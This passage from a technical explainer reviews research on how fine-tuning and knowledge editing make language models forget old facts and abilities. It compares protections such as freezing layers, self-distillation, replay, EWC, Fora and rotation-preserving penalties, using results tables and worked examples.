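AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the null space is responsible. To protect old facts, AlphaEdit is designed to put new ones in directions that old knowledge hardly uses. Later training may be able to overwrite those directions without increasing its own error, which would leave the new facts unprotected. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that AlphaEdit's default projector removes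 so few directions.

Freezing the edited layers did not prevent the loss of edits. When only the other layers were trained, the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 fell from 96% to 72%, and that of 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 60%. Although the weights that held the new facts stayed fixed, training changed the layers that supply their keys and use their values.

Erasing an edit doesn't necessarily bring back the old fact. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London".

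## Fine-tuning on questions and answers: how much old knowledge goes, and what freezing or self-distillation saves

Fine-tuning can erase facts from a model's original training as well as facts that someone edited in later. Training on questions and answers often teaches the model both a particular answer format and answers it did not know. To find out which of the two causes the loss of unrelated facts, researchers check what the model knows before they train it.

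### More examples, fewer correct answers

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. Before training, they had each model complete 21 differently worded sentences about every fact, ten times each. They then sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never got right to those it got right more than three quarters of the time. Each training run used facts from a single group, all on ten location-related topics. The test questions covered those ten topics and 14 others.

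The Llama 3 models did best after only 240 examples. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,920 facts it had never got right, it scored 8.86 points lower than after training on 240 such facts. The larger figure in their abstract, "up to 14%", is the 13.69-point gap between training on 1,920 facts the model never got right and training on 240 facts it sometimes got right, so it combines the effects of more data and different data.

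These scores give equal weight to all five groups of test questions, including facts the model never knew. Accuracy on the best-known group is a more direct measure of collateral loss. After training on 1,920 examples, the results in percent were:

| Model and test topics | Trained on never-known facts | Trained on best-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, same topics | 83.5 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, other topics | 80.3 | 88.4 |
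| Llama 3 70B, same topics | 72.1 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, other topics | 85.7 | 92.3 |

Both columns use the same learning rate and number of examples, so the gaps come from the choice of training facts. The larger model was at least as vulnerable as the smaller one, and its gap on questions about the same topics was almost twice the smaller model's.

The 8B model had not even learned most of the new facts. It saw each one once, and after training it correctly answered only about 17% of the training questions whose answers it had not known before.

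Ye and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on well-known facts, using the ten most likely first tokens of the answer. The divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then rose, most steeply after training on facts the model rarely or never got right. Accuracy on the well-known facts fell as the divergence rose. This fits the rule from *RL's Razor* that divergence predicts forgetting, although *RL's Razor* measured divergence on the new task, not on old facts.

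### Undoing part of the training

If some weight changes only do harm, reversing them should bring back old knowledge. Ye and colleagues ranked the weights of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B by relative change, the size of the change divided by the original value. They reset the most-changed weights to their original values, a few percent at a time, and tested the model again. After training on 1,920 examples, the scores on the same topics, averaged over the five groups, were:

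| Share of weights reset | Trained on never-known facts | Trained on facts known 50–75% of the time | Trained on best-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0 | 57.7 | 55.2 |
| 5% | 49.9 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 6.9 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Developers can set the strength of protection after training by choosing what share of the weights to reset. Resetting does no harm up to a point, beyond which the model collapses. That point differs between training sets, so a developer would need test questions to find a safe setting. In the model trained on never-known facts, resetting 20% of the weights raised the score on other topics from 49.4% to 54.5%. Accuracy on its training questions fell from 16.6% to 15.2%, but the model had learned few of the new facts to begin with.

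Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates were unnecessary. That figure is a share of the total relative change, which divides each weight's change by its original value and so inflates changes to weights that started close to zero. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0002 counts as much as one that goes from 0.1 to 0.2. The experiment shows that a model can do without many of these changes, but not that 90% of what training did was useless.

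### Known facts that the training data leaves out

Training fewer numbers is another way to limit the change. In LoRA, the addition to a weight matrix W₀ is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the LoRA rank is 64, B and A together have about 3% as many entries as W₀. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) used LoRA to teach a model between 1 and 3,000 new facts. It treats a question and its answer as one fact, and counts the fact as known if the model answers correctly. It notes that models trained with LoRA still hallucinate, meaning they state false things as fact.

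Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tracked individual facts during LoRA fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of biology in which "nucleus", for example, has the identifier GO:0005634. They trained on 400 terms and held back another 400. Before fine-tuning, the model already knew 43 of the 800 identifiers, 22 in the training set and 21 in the held-back set. Over 20 passes through the training data, the fine-tuned model got 24 of those 43 wrong at least once.

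Whether the model kept a known fact depended mostly on whether that fact was in the training set. Averaged over the run, the model lost the known facts in the training set at about a tenth of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). The estimate is rough because it rests on only 43 facts, but even at the upper end of the interval, repeating a known fact cut the rate of loss by about two thirds. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found no sign that facts that appear more often in the biomedical literature were safer, but a sample this small could easily miss such an effect.

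An average score would have hidden much of this. Of the 379 held-back terms the model got wrong at the start, it got 22 right at some point during training, so it could have lost all 21 held-back identifiers it knew without much change in its overall score.

Repeating old facts in the training set protects those facts, but no training set can include everything a model has learned. Methods that protect facts the developer didn't list are therefore more useful.

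### Are new facts the cause?

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and hallucinate more once they have learned the unfamiliar ones. A common explanation was that a model may learn to guess if every training example rewards an answer, including answers it has no basis for. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made this argument in a 2023 talk.

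Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue instead that new facts interfere with old ones. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so it is a form of collateral loss.

They asked the original model each EntityQuestions question 20 times, each time after three different solved examples, and kept only the facts it always or never got right. These went into three sets:

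- Known: 8,000 facts that the model always got right, used in training. Accuracy on them shows whether the model has learned the task.
- Unknown: 8,000 facts that it never got right, also used in training. Accuracy on them shows how many new facts it has learned.
- Held-out: other facts that it always got right, not used in training. Accuracy on them shows how much old knowledge survives.

The facts were of four types, including the country a place is in and the language of an artistic work. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B.

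During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on Held-out facts reached 93%. It then began to learn the Unknown facts, and Held-out accuracy fell to 78%. Accuracy stopped falling once the model had finished learning the Unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out of training, Held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%.

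Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern but lost less, ending at 85% to 86%. Losses were larger on facts that a model recalled less reliably. Accuracy fell by 18 to 19 points on facts that the two larger models had got right in only some of the 20 attempts.

The exception was facts that the 1.5B model never gave as its top answer but could sometimes produce when sampling at random. Training on Known facts alone cut accuracy on these from around 15% to 17% to about 4% or 5%, while training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Fine-tuning can therefore damage weak knowledge even when it teaches nothing new, so leaving out unfamiliar facts doesn't fully protect what the model already knows.

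### Freezing parts of the network

If learning new facts does most of the damage, a developer who only wants to teach a format can try to prevent the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues froze most of the 1.5B model and trained the rest on the same mixture of Known and Unknown facts. An MLP layer in this model has three weight matrices. Two of them, called gate and up, expand the activations, and the third, called down, compresses them again. Accuracy in percent was:

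| Weights trained | Unknown (new facts) | Known (task) | Held-out (old facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| MLP layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Gate and up matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Down matrices only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no Unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Freezing attention did not reduce the loss of old facts. Freezing the MLP layers saved nearly all of them, but the model learned almost none of the new facts and did slightly worse on the task. Between these extremes, the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it lost. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing works by stopping the model from learning new facts, whichever part of it they freeze.

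Two runs do not fit this pattern well. Training only the query or only the value matrix in attention taught the model fewer than 1% of the new facts, yet Held-out accuracy was 90.1%, three points lower than after training all of attention. These two runs also had the lowest scores on Known facts, so the model may have missed some Held-out answers because it learned the format poorly, not because it lost knowledge.

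MEMIT can write thousands of facts into the down matrices of a few layers, whereas ordinary training of the down matrix in every layer taught the model fewer than one in ten facts. Part of a network can evidently store more facts than gradient descent will put there in a given run.

Which layers to freeze also depends on the model, so a developer can't simply copy the choice from one model to another. Kaplan and colleagues report that in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, limiting training to attention was not enough to prevent forgetting, and they had to train only a single attention matrix.

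### Self-distillation

Freezing is no help to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They trained for one pass on Known facts, so that the model learned the format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. They then continued on Known and Unknown facts together, minimizing

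total loss = error on the training answers + λ × distance from the teacher

The distance is a KL divergence, averaged over the tokens of the training examples:

distance = τ² × average of KL(teacher at temperature τ ‖ current model at temperature τ)

The temperature τ controls how much weight the comparison gives to unlikely tokens. Setting τ below 1 concentrates the comparison on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

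The penalty applies to the same examples that teach the new facts, so it may seem that it should block them. A small calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose the training answer for an invented town is "Greece", while the teacher gives 60% to Spain, 10% to Greece and 30% to other countries. If τ is 1 and training can set the probabilities freely, the total loss is lowest when

probability of an answer = (t + λ × teacher's probability) / (1 + λ)

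where t is 1 for the training answer and 0 for every other answer.

| λ | Greece | Spain | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | 28% | 48% | 24% |

At λ = 1, the model answers "Greece" but still gives Spain half of its old probability. In this example, the new answer stays ahead as long as λ is below 2. Without the penalty, training keeps pushing the probability of Greece towards 100% long after the model gets the answer right. This extra push doesn't increase the number of facts the model gets right, and a moderate λ removes it. By the same reasoning, the new answer must get at least half of the probability when τ is 0.5 and λ is 1.

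The experimental results support this. The 1.5B model learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts with self-distillation and 94.6% without it. Its Held-out accuracy, which measures old knowledge, was 90.8% with self-distillation and 78.0% without it. In both larger models, Held-out accuracy stayed at about 95%.

Kaplan and colleagues compared this with methods that restrict the weights instead of the outputs. Each row gives a method at its best setting:

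| Method | Unknown (%) | Held-out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Weight decay (pulls all weights towards zero) | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Penalty on distance from the saved weights | 94.9 | 80.9 |
| EWC (the same, but stronger for important weights) | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |

When Kaplan and colleagues raised the strength of EWC (elastic weight consolidation), one of the weight-based methods, Held-out accuracy reached 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. EWC was at some disadvantage because it needs the old training data to work out which weights matter. Kaplan and colleagues did not have that data and used a sample of Known facts instead.

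Changing λ in self-distillation had a milder effect. At 0.1 and 0.5, the model learned quickly but lost more old knowledge. At 1.5, it lost less but needed many more passes to learn the new facts, so the main drawback of stronger protection, at least in this range, was longer training. When the teacher was the original model, which had not yet learned the format, the student learned slowly and had lower Held-out accuracy than with any other teacher tested. A teacher saved after one pass gave the best protection, and teachers saved later had already begun to lose facts.

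### Which old facts are at risk

To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes as names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the invented facts with both kinds of name.

Held-out accuracy fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than about 4 with a million codes. This difference is hard to explain by saying that the model learned to guess, because both sets of facts gave it the same practice in answering questions it had no basis for. It also counts against the idea that the model ran out of room, since a million facts of either kind should take up similar space.

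Mixtures of the two gave intermediate results. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random code, and measured how similar the original model's activations were to those for real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in Held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
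| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with the same picture of keys and values that underlies MEMIT, except that each key now produces support for an answer. One small training step on a new fact j, with learning rate η, changes the support for answer y to an old question h by

η × (how strongly the step favours y) × (overlap of keys j and h)

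Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when these pushes add up to more than the margin by which it favoured the right answer. The overlap has the same role here as p(i, j) in Hu and colleagues' formula for edits.

For many new facts, the theory predicts that the risk of forgetting depends on the sum of the squared overlaps. The measurements don't fit that prediction if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps. A million codes would then have about 40 times the total of 10,000 name-like places, yet they did less damage. Activations for very different inputs often share a large component, so the raw similarity probably overstates how much the codes overlap with real cities. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as qualitative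 and use it only to predict which conditions do more harm. It does this well, and a developer could apply it before training by checking how similar the new subjects are to those the model already knows.

The account may also explain why the output penalty did better than the weight penalties. A penalty on the size of a weight change does not depend on which answers the change favours. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, a penalty on distance from the saved weights left the fall near 10 points. Self-distillation reduced it to about 3 points, even when Kaplan and colleagues applied its output penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. Applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The balance among plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece, is apparently what needs protecting.

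### A test on ordinary instructions

Because most training data does not consist of isolated facts, Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. They then tested it on 229 factual questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. To measure how well it had learned to follow instructions, they had another language model compare its responses to 200 instructions with reference answers.

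| Method | Answers preferred (%) | Old facts at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| No protection | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Self-distillation again did not measurably reduce the improvement in answers, while freezing reduced it by about three points. But the preference scores vary by one or two points from run to run. The damage was also small even without protection. Accuracy on old facts rose to 86.9% partway through unprotected training, then fell to 79.5%, which is 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the original model.

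### When the model keeps the facts but stops explaining

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found in *InstructReplay* that teaching a model facts can damage its other behaviour far more than its knowledge. They fine-tuned three instruction-following models of three to four billion parameters (SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 questions and answers from either engineering texts or biomedical articles. The biomedical articles came out between May and August 2026, after all three models were released.

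Across the six combinations of model and subject, scores fell by an average of 35 points on four benchmarks that require a written answer, covering instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The average fall was 0.4 points on MMLU, where Shi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options and the model wrote nothing. The models had started to answer everything as briefly as the training data did. The median response on IFEval, an instruction-following test, shrank from 190 words to 20. One model wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter urging a friend to vote.

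Their method, InstructReplay, protects the way the model answers general requests. The original model first answers 9,600 general instructions, and these answers are saved. Training then mixes equal numbers of new facts and saved answers, and adds a KL penalty of strength λ for diverging from the original model on the saved answers.

With λ at 0.25, the average decline over five benchmarks was 2.4 points instead of 28.1. The models learned the new facts as well as before. Shi and colleagues then changed what they replayed. In the table, the gain in new facts is the rise in the share of test questions answered correctly, and the other columns are changes in points:

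| Protected material | Gain in new facts | Average decline | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 | −0.4 |
| The new training answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 | +0.1 |
| Free text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Dataset's own answers to the instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 | −7.4 | −5.3 |
| Model's answers, ordinary training | 15.0 | 3.1 | −4.0 | −0.9 |
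| Model's answers, KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

The second row is close to what Kaplan and colleagues did, since their penalty also applies to the new training examples, but here it achieved little. Shi and colleagues used a smaller λ, which may have mattered. Their choice of teacher may have mattered too, since they used the original model, before fine-tuning, which was the weakest teacher in the experiments on held-out facts. The studies also tested different material. Held-out facts look just like the training questions, so a penalty on those questions can protect them, but it may not protect the tasks Shi and colleagues tested, such as writing a letter or a computer program, which look nothing like the training questions.

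Replaying the dataset's answers lowered MMLU scores the most. SmolLM3 lost 18.2 points after training on one subject and 12.3 after training on the other, far more than it lost without any protection. The model may have fit the replayed text as new material, as in the Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues.

InstructReplay did not protect MMLU scores, which fell slightly more with it than without it. The InstructReplay results are evidence about protecting behaviour, and they don't show how many old facts the models would still have produced in a written answer. Some may have been lost. In one of the six cases, the original SmolLM3 answered 50 of 512 engineering questions correctly and the trained model answered 79. The trained model gained 59 correct answers, but 30 of the original 50 no longer counted as correct, even though training had covered those facts. Some of the 30 may be answers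 on which the three language models used as judges did not agree.

Shi and colleagues tested the strength setting λ at 0, 0.25, 1 and 4 with two of the models on the engineering questions. Most of the benefit came from raising λ from 0 to 0.25, which reduced Qwen3's average decline from 20.3 to 1.4 points. At 4, its decline was slightly smaller, but it lost a quarter of its gain in new facts.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

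These methods all add something to ordinary fine-tuning, but Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of the damage comes from training with steps that are too large. In their tests, a smaller learning rate substantially reduced the loss of general abilities, though not always completely, while performance on the new task stayed comparable. They also tested averaging the old and new models, penalizing weight changes, LoRA, and their own method, which changes how much each token counts in training. Their method gave the best balance, but none eliminated the trade-off.

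Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, put this position to a harder test. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions, on the use of software tools and on questions from the American bar exam, with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. They compared ordinary SFT with a newer form of self-distillation in which the model writes its own answers, and a copy of it that has seen the correct answer guides each token. For each method they chose the setting with the best sum of gains on the new task and changes in old abilities. The results in points were:

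| Task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss of old abilities | Self-distillation, gain | Self-distillation, loss of old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

For chemistry and tool use, a well-chosen learning rate made special protection almost unnecessary, but developers who look only at the new task can easily miss it. Choosing the setting with the highest chemistry score would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry and lost 7.1 more points on old abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the error on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones during training.

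On the bar exam, by contrast, when Joshi and colleagues allowed old abilities to drop by at most three points, ordinary SFT gained only 7.3 points, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. Smaller steps protected the old abilities there mostly by preventing the model from learning the new task.

Taking smaller steps doesn't always reduce the damage. In the two-weight example from the beginning, unprotected training does the same damage whether it takes ten steps or a thousand, unless it stops early. In a real network, a lower learning rate can prevent overshooting and lead training to a different solution, which may be why the chemistry and tool-use results were so good. But if a new fact overlaps with old ones, the weights still have to change enough for the model to learn it.

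A large learning rate doesn't explain several of the other results. Ye and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 in every run and still found gaps of 7 to 18 points on well-known facts, depending on which facts they trained on. Kaplan and colleagues used 0.00005, partly because it caused fewer hallucinations than other rates. At that rate, random codes did almost no harm and name-like places did a great deal. A larger rate may make interference worse, but it can't explain this difference, because both conditions used the same rate.

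It is less clear how much the learning rate contributed to the loss in the other two studies. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a rate of 0.00001 with LoRA, a tenth of what Shi and colleagues used for their LoRA runs, and the model still gave wrong answers at some point for more than half of the identifiers it had known. But they tried no other rate, and even small steps can add up over 20 passes through the data. Shi and colleagues also used 0.00001 for their main runs. Their models became terse within 300 steps, and a lower rate might have preserved more of their original style. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss was in written answers, while scores on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable. For this kind of loss, a lower learning rate is easy to try before adding replay.

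It is less promising when the aim is to teach thousands of new facts about familiar kinds of things. Testing this would require training at several learning rates until the model had learned the same number of new facts each time, then comparing how much old knowledge remained.

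## Protecting weights or protecting outputs: the Fora experiments

A developer who wants to preserve old knowledge has to choose what to protect and how strongly. In the tests on held-out facts, an output penalty beat every weight penalty even when each method ran at its best setting, which suggests that what is protected can matter more than how strongly. Several experiments on other abilities suggest the same, though some of them test each method at only one strength.

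### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known weight penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimizes

target loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where θ₀ᵢ is the old value of weight i and θᵢ is its new value. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which makes changes to sensitive weights more costly, as in FisherEdit. L2-SP, a simpler method from 2018, leaves out Fᵢ and penalizes all movement away from the old weights equally.

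In the two-weight example from the beginning, EWC finds the solution that does no damage. The old facts use only w, so F is zero for u and the penalty applies only to w. L2-SP penalizes both weights equally, with λ(w² + u²), which brings back the trade-off.

But EWC, like FisherEdit, ignores interactions between weights, so it misses cases where two changes cancel out. Suppose the intended change requires w to reach 1, and the damage to old facts is (w − u)². Moving both weights to 1 would make the full change with no damage. But since the old facts are equally sensitive to w and u, EWC penalizes both, and the objective becomes (1 − w)² + λ(w² + u²). Its minimum is at u = 0 and w = 1 / (1 + λ). For λ = 1, w reaches only half its target, and the damage is 0.25.

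### KnowledgeEditor's two limits

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) made an early direct comparison of weight and output protection in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They trained KnowledgeEditor's network to make an edit while keeping a measure of side effects below a limit m, so a smaller m means stronger protection. The main version measures the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to other questions. The alternative measures the length of the weight change, √Σ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)².

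De Cao and colleagues tested both versions on a small BERT model that judges whether claims are true and a small BART model that answers questions. The results in percent were:

| Method | Claims: edits that worked | Claims: other answers kept | Questions: edits that worked | Questions: other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a weight limit | 100.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
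| KnowledgeEditor, weight limit | 99.1 | 45.1 | 99.1 | 46.7 |
| KnowledgeEditor, output limit | 98.8 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 98.7 |

With the weight limit, KnowledgeEditor did far more damage than fine-tuning with no limit, probably because its training contained no information about other questions. Any small enough weight change that made the edit was acceptable, whatever else it altered. Training with the output limit included other questions, so KnowledgeEditor could learn which changes did not affect their answers.

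The second row shows that a weight limit can preserve old answers. It gives results for a 2020 method by Chen Zhu and colleagues, which fine-tunes the model but limits how far each weight can move. De Cao and colleagues tried five limits, and even with the best one, about one in five edits failed on the question-answering task. The very low figures for KnowledgeEditor's weight limit therefore reflect that limit's use in a trained editor and don't apply to weight limits in general.

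### How Fora builds its protected set

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, protect the internal directions that a particular ability uses. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 500 to 1,000 example inputs for the ability through the model, and record the activations x that enter each weight matrix. This step needs no correct answers.
2. Average xxᵀ over all tokens, as MEMIT does for old keys. The 16 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the activations are strongest, and they form the columns of a matrix Q.
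3. Compute the projector P_Q = I − QQᵀ, which removes the part of an activation that lies along those 16 directions.
4. Train a full matrix M on the new task, but add only P_U M P_Q to the original weights.

As with AlphaEdit's null-space projection, this update can't change the layer's output for activations that lie entirely within the protected directions. Here, those directions come from one ability rather than from a broad sample of old keys.

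The other projector, P_U, comes from the weights. Any weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each with a gain called a singular value. P_U stops the update from writing along the 100 output directions with the largest gains. Fora also has a small second update that rescales the remaining gains, and only this second update can respond to the protected directions.

The natural rival is a projector P_V that blocks the 100 input directions with the largest gains. These directions reflect everything the model has learned, so they may not match the ones that a single ability uses. Suppose that translation produces the activation (0.8, 0.6), the new task produces (1, 0), and the largest gain is along the first axis. An update to one output is a row of two numbers:

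- P_Q allows only multiples of (0.6, −0.8). The row (1, −1.33) shifts the new task's output by 1 and translation's output by zero.
- P_V allows only rows of the form (0, b). They can't affect the new task's output at all, but they shift translation's output by 0.6b.

### What Fora preserved

Zhou and Xie first fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on 5,000 examples of translation between English and Chinese. They then trained this version on 1,000 examples from COGS, a task in which the model converts English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. Each figure is an average over five random seeds:

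| Method | COGS answers correct (%) | Translation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before COGS training | – | 4.35 |
| No protection | 99.00 | 4.74 |
| Projector from the weights | 98.92 | 4.86 |
| EWC | 98.84 | 4.77 |
| L2-SP | 98.48 | 4.75 |
| Output matching | 92.12 | 4.39 |
| Fora | 98.68 | 4.39 |

Fora prevented about 90% of the rise in perplexity. Perplexity varied by about 0.2 between seeds, but for every seed it was 0.14 to 0.55 lower with Fora than without protection. The damage was small even without protection, however. The unprotected model's score on chrF, which measures how closely translations match a reference, fell only from 0.413 to 0.405.

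Output matching penalizes divergence from the old model's outputs on the new task's inputs. It preserved translation as well as Fora did, but the model learned COGS less well. The old model's outputs on COGS sentences probably looked nothing like the required notation, so the penalty would have discouraged the answers that training was meant to teach.

EWC and L2-SP were no better than no protection, but a penalty that is too weak would give the same result. Zhou and Xie's list of training settings doesn't include a penalty weight for either method. A stronger penalty might have preserved translation but lowered performance on COGS, much as Kaplan and colleagues preserved more old facts but taught the model fewer new ones when they strengthened EWC. The COGS results therefore don't show how well either penalty could do at its best setting.

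With GSM8K as the new task, the methods differed little. All scored between 46.07% and 46.87%, while scores for the same method typically varied by about a point between seeds. Perplexity rose only from 4.35 to 4.40 without protection and stayed at 4.35 with Fora. Zhou and Xie give no GSM8K score for the translation model before this training, so the similar results may only mean that it had little left to learn.

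They also reversed the roles, teaching translation to a version of the model already fine-tuned on GSM8K. Its GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.3 points without protection, 2.4 with EWC, 2.6 with L2-SP and 0.9 with Fora. Translation was slightly worse with Fora, reaching a chrF of 0.390 compared with 0.396 without it.

In this reversed test, Zhou and Xie varied the strength of protection by changing the number of directions in Q. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 48.6% and 49.0% whether Q had 4 directions or 64. The projector built from the weights blocks 100 input directions, but accuracy with it was 47.1%, slightly below the 47.4% without protection. This is the study's clearest evidence that the choice of directions matters more than their number.

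Ordinary low-rank training may sometimes do as well as Fora, which complicates the case for Fora's design. DoRA, a variant of LoRA with no protected set, reached a translation perplexity of 4.38 and got 96.9% of COGS answers right. A low-rank version of Fora with half as many trainable parameters had the same perplexity and got 94.5% right. This evidence is tentative because DoRA's figures come from only three seeds.

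Zhou and Xie describe the small update that rescales gains as a controlled channel, but nothing in the formula limits its size. When they trained this update alone on SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems, GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.7%. In the main experiments, the update made almost no difference to learning or preservation.

### From translation to facts

Zhou and Xie protected translation and arithmetic but did not test factual recall. A model probably uses many of the same steps to translate different sentences, so a few hundred examples can reveal directions that most translations use. Recalling that Milan is in Italy also depends on what distinguishes Milan from other cities, but the strongest directions mostly carry what the inputs have in common. Sixteen directions taken from factual questions might protect the question format and some common relations, but there are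 too few to give each of thousands of subjects its own.

Q may also be less specific to one ability than its construction suggests. Zhou and Xie don't subtract the average activation before computing Q, so it may mainly capture what activations for very different texts have in common. In that case, Fora may protect many abilities at once, perhaps including some factual recall. Zhou and Xie plan to compare Q with random directions, but a Q built from unrelated text would be a harder test, because it would show whether the directions have to come from the protected ability.

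### Rotation-Preserving SFT

A weight-derived protected set can still be useful with a different form of protection. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a penalty instead of a projector:

total loss = target loss + λ × Σ ‖U_kᵀ (W − W₀) V_k‖²

The sum runs over the protected weight matrices. W₀ is the original matrix, W is the fine-tuned one, and U_k and V_k contain the k output and input directions with the largest gains. The penalty applies only to changes that connect one of these input directions to one of these output directions. Setting k to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and setting it to the full size of the matrix gives the same penalty as L2-SP.

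The paper's reason for protecting this block is that it serves as a substitute for Fisher information and takes less computation. In one matrix of the first attention layer, the protected block made up about 5% of the full block of directions but accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients. It is therefore more sensitive than average, although most of the sensitivity lies outside it.

The experiments keep λ at 1, so the only evidence about the effect of changing it is theoretical. In a simple local model, a weight direction with gradient g and curvature h moves by g/h without protection and by g/(h + 2λ) with it. If h and λ are both 1, protection reduces the movement to a third, which prevents about 89% of the damage to old abilities but also loses 44% of the improvement on the new task. Protection is therefore worthwhile only for directions that old abilities depend on strongly, and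 if k is too large, many other directions are protected too.

The paper tests different values of k by training on about 25,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and six others, which cover science, specialist knowledge, instruction-following, safety and truthfulness:

| k | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, other | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, other |
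|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| 0 (no protection) | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| 256 | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| 768 | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| 2,048 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Full size | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |

For Qwen, raising k steadily reduced the loss outside mathematics. The gain in mathematics was largest at k = 768, so moderate protection improved both scores. Llama lost nothing on average even without protection, and the full-size penalty prevented almost all of its learning. The same kind of penalty had no visible effect in Zhou and Xie's experiments, so testing this kind of penalty at only one strength can reveal little about it.

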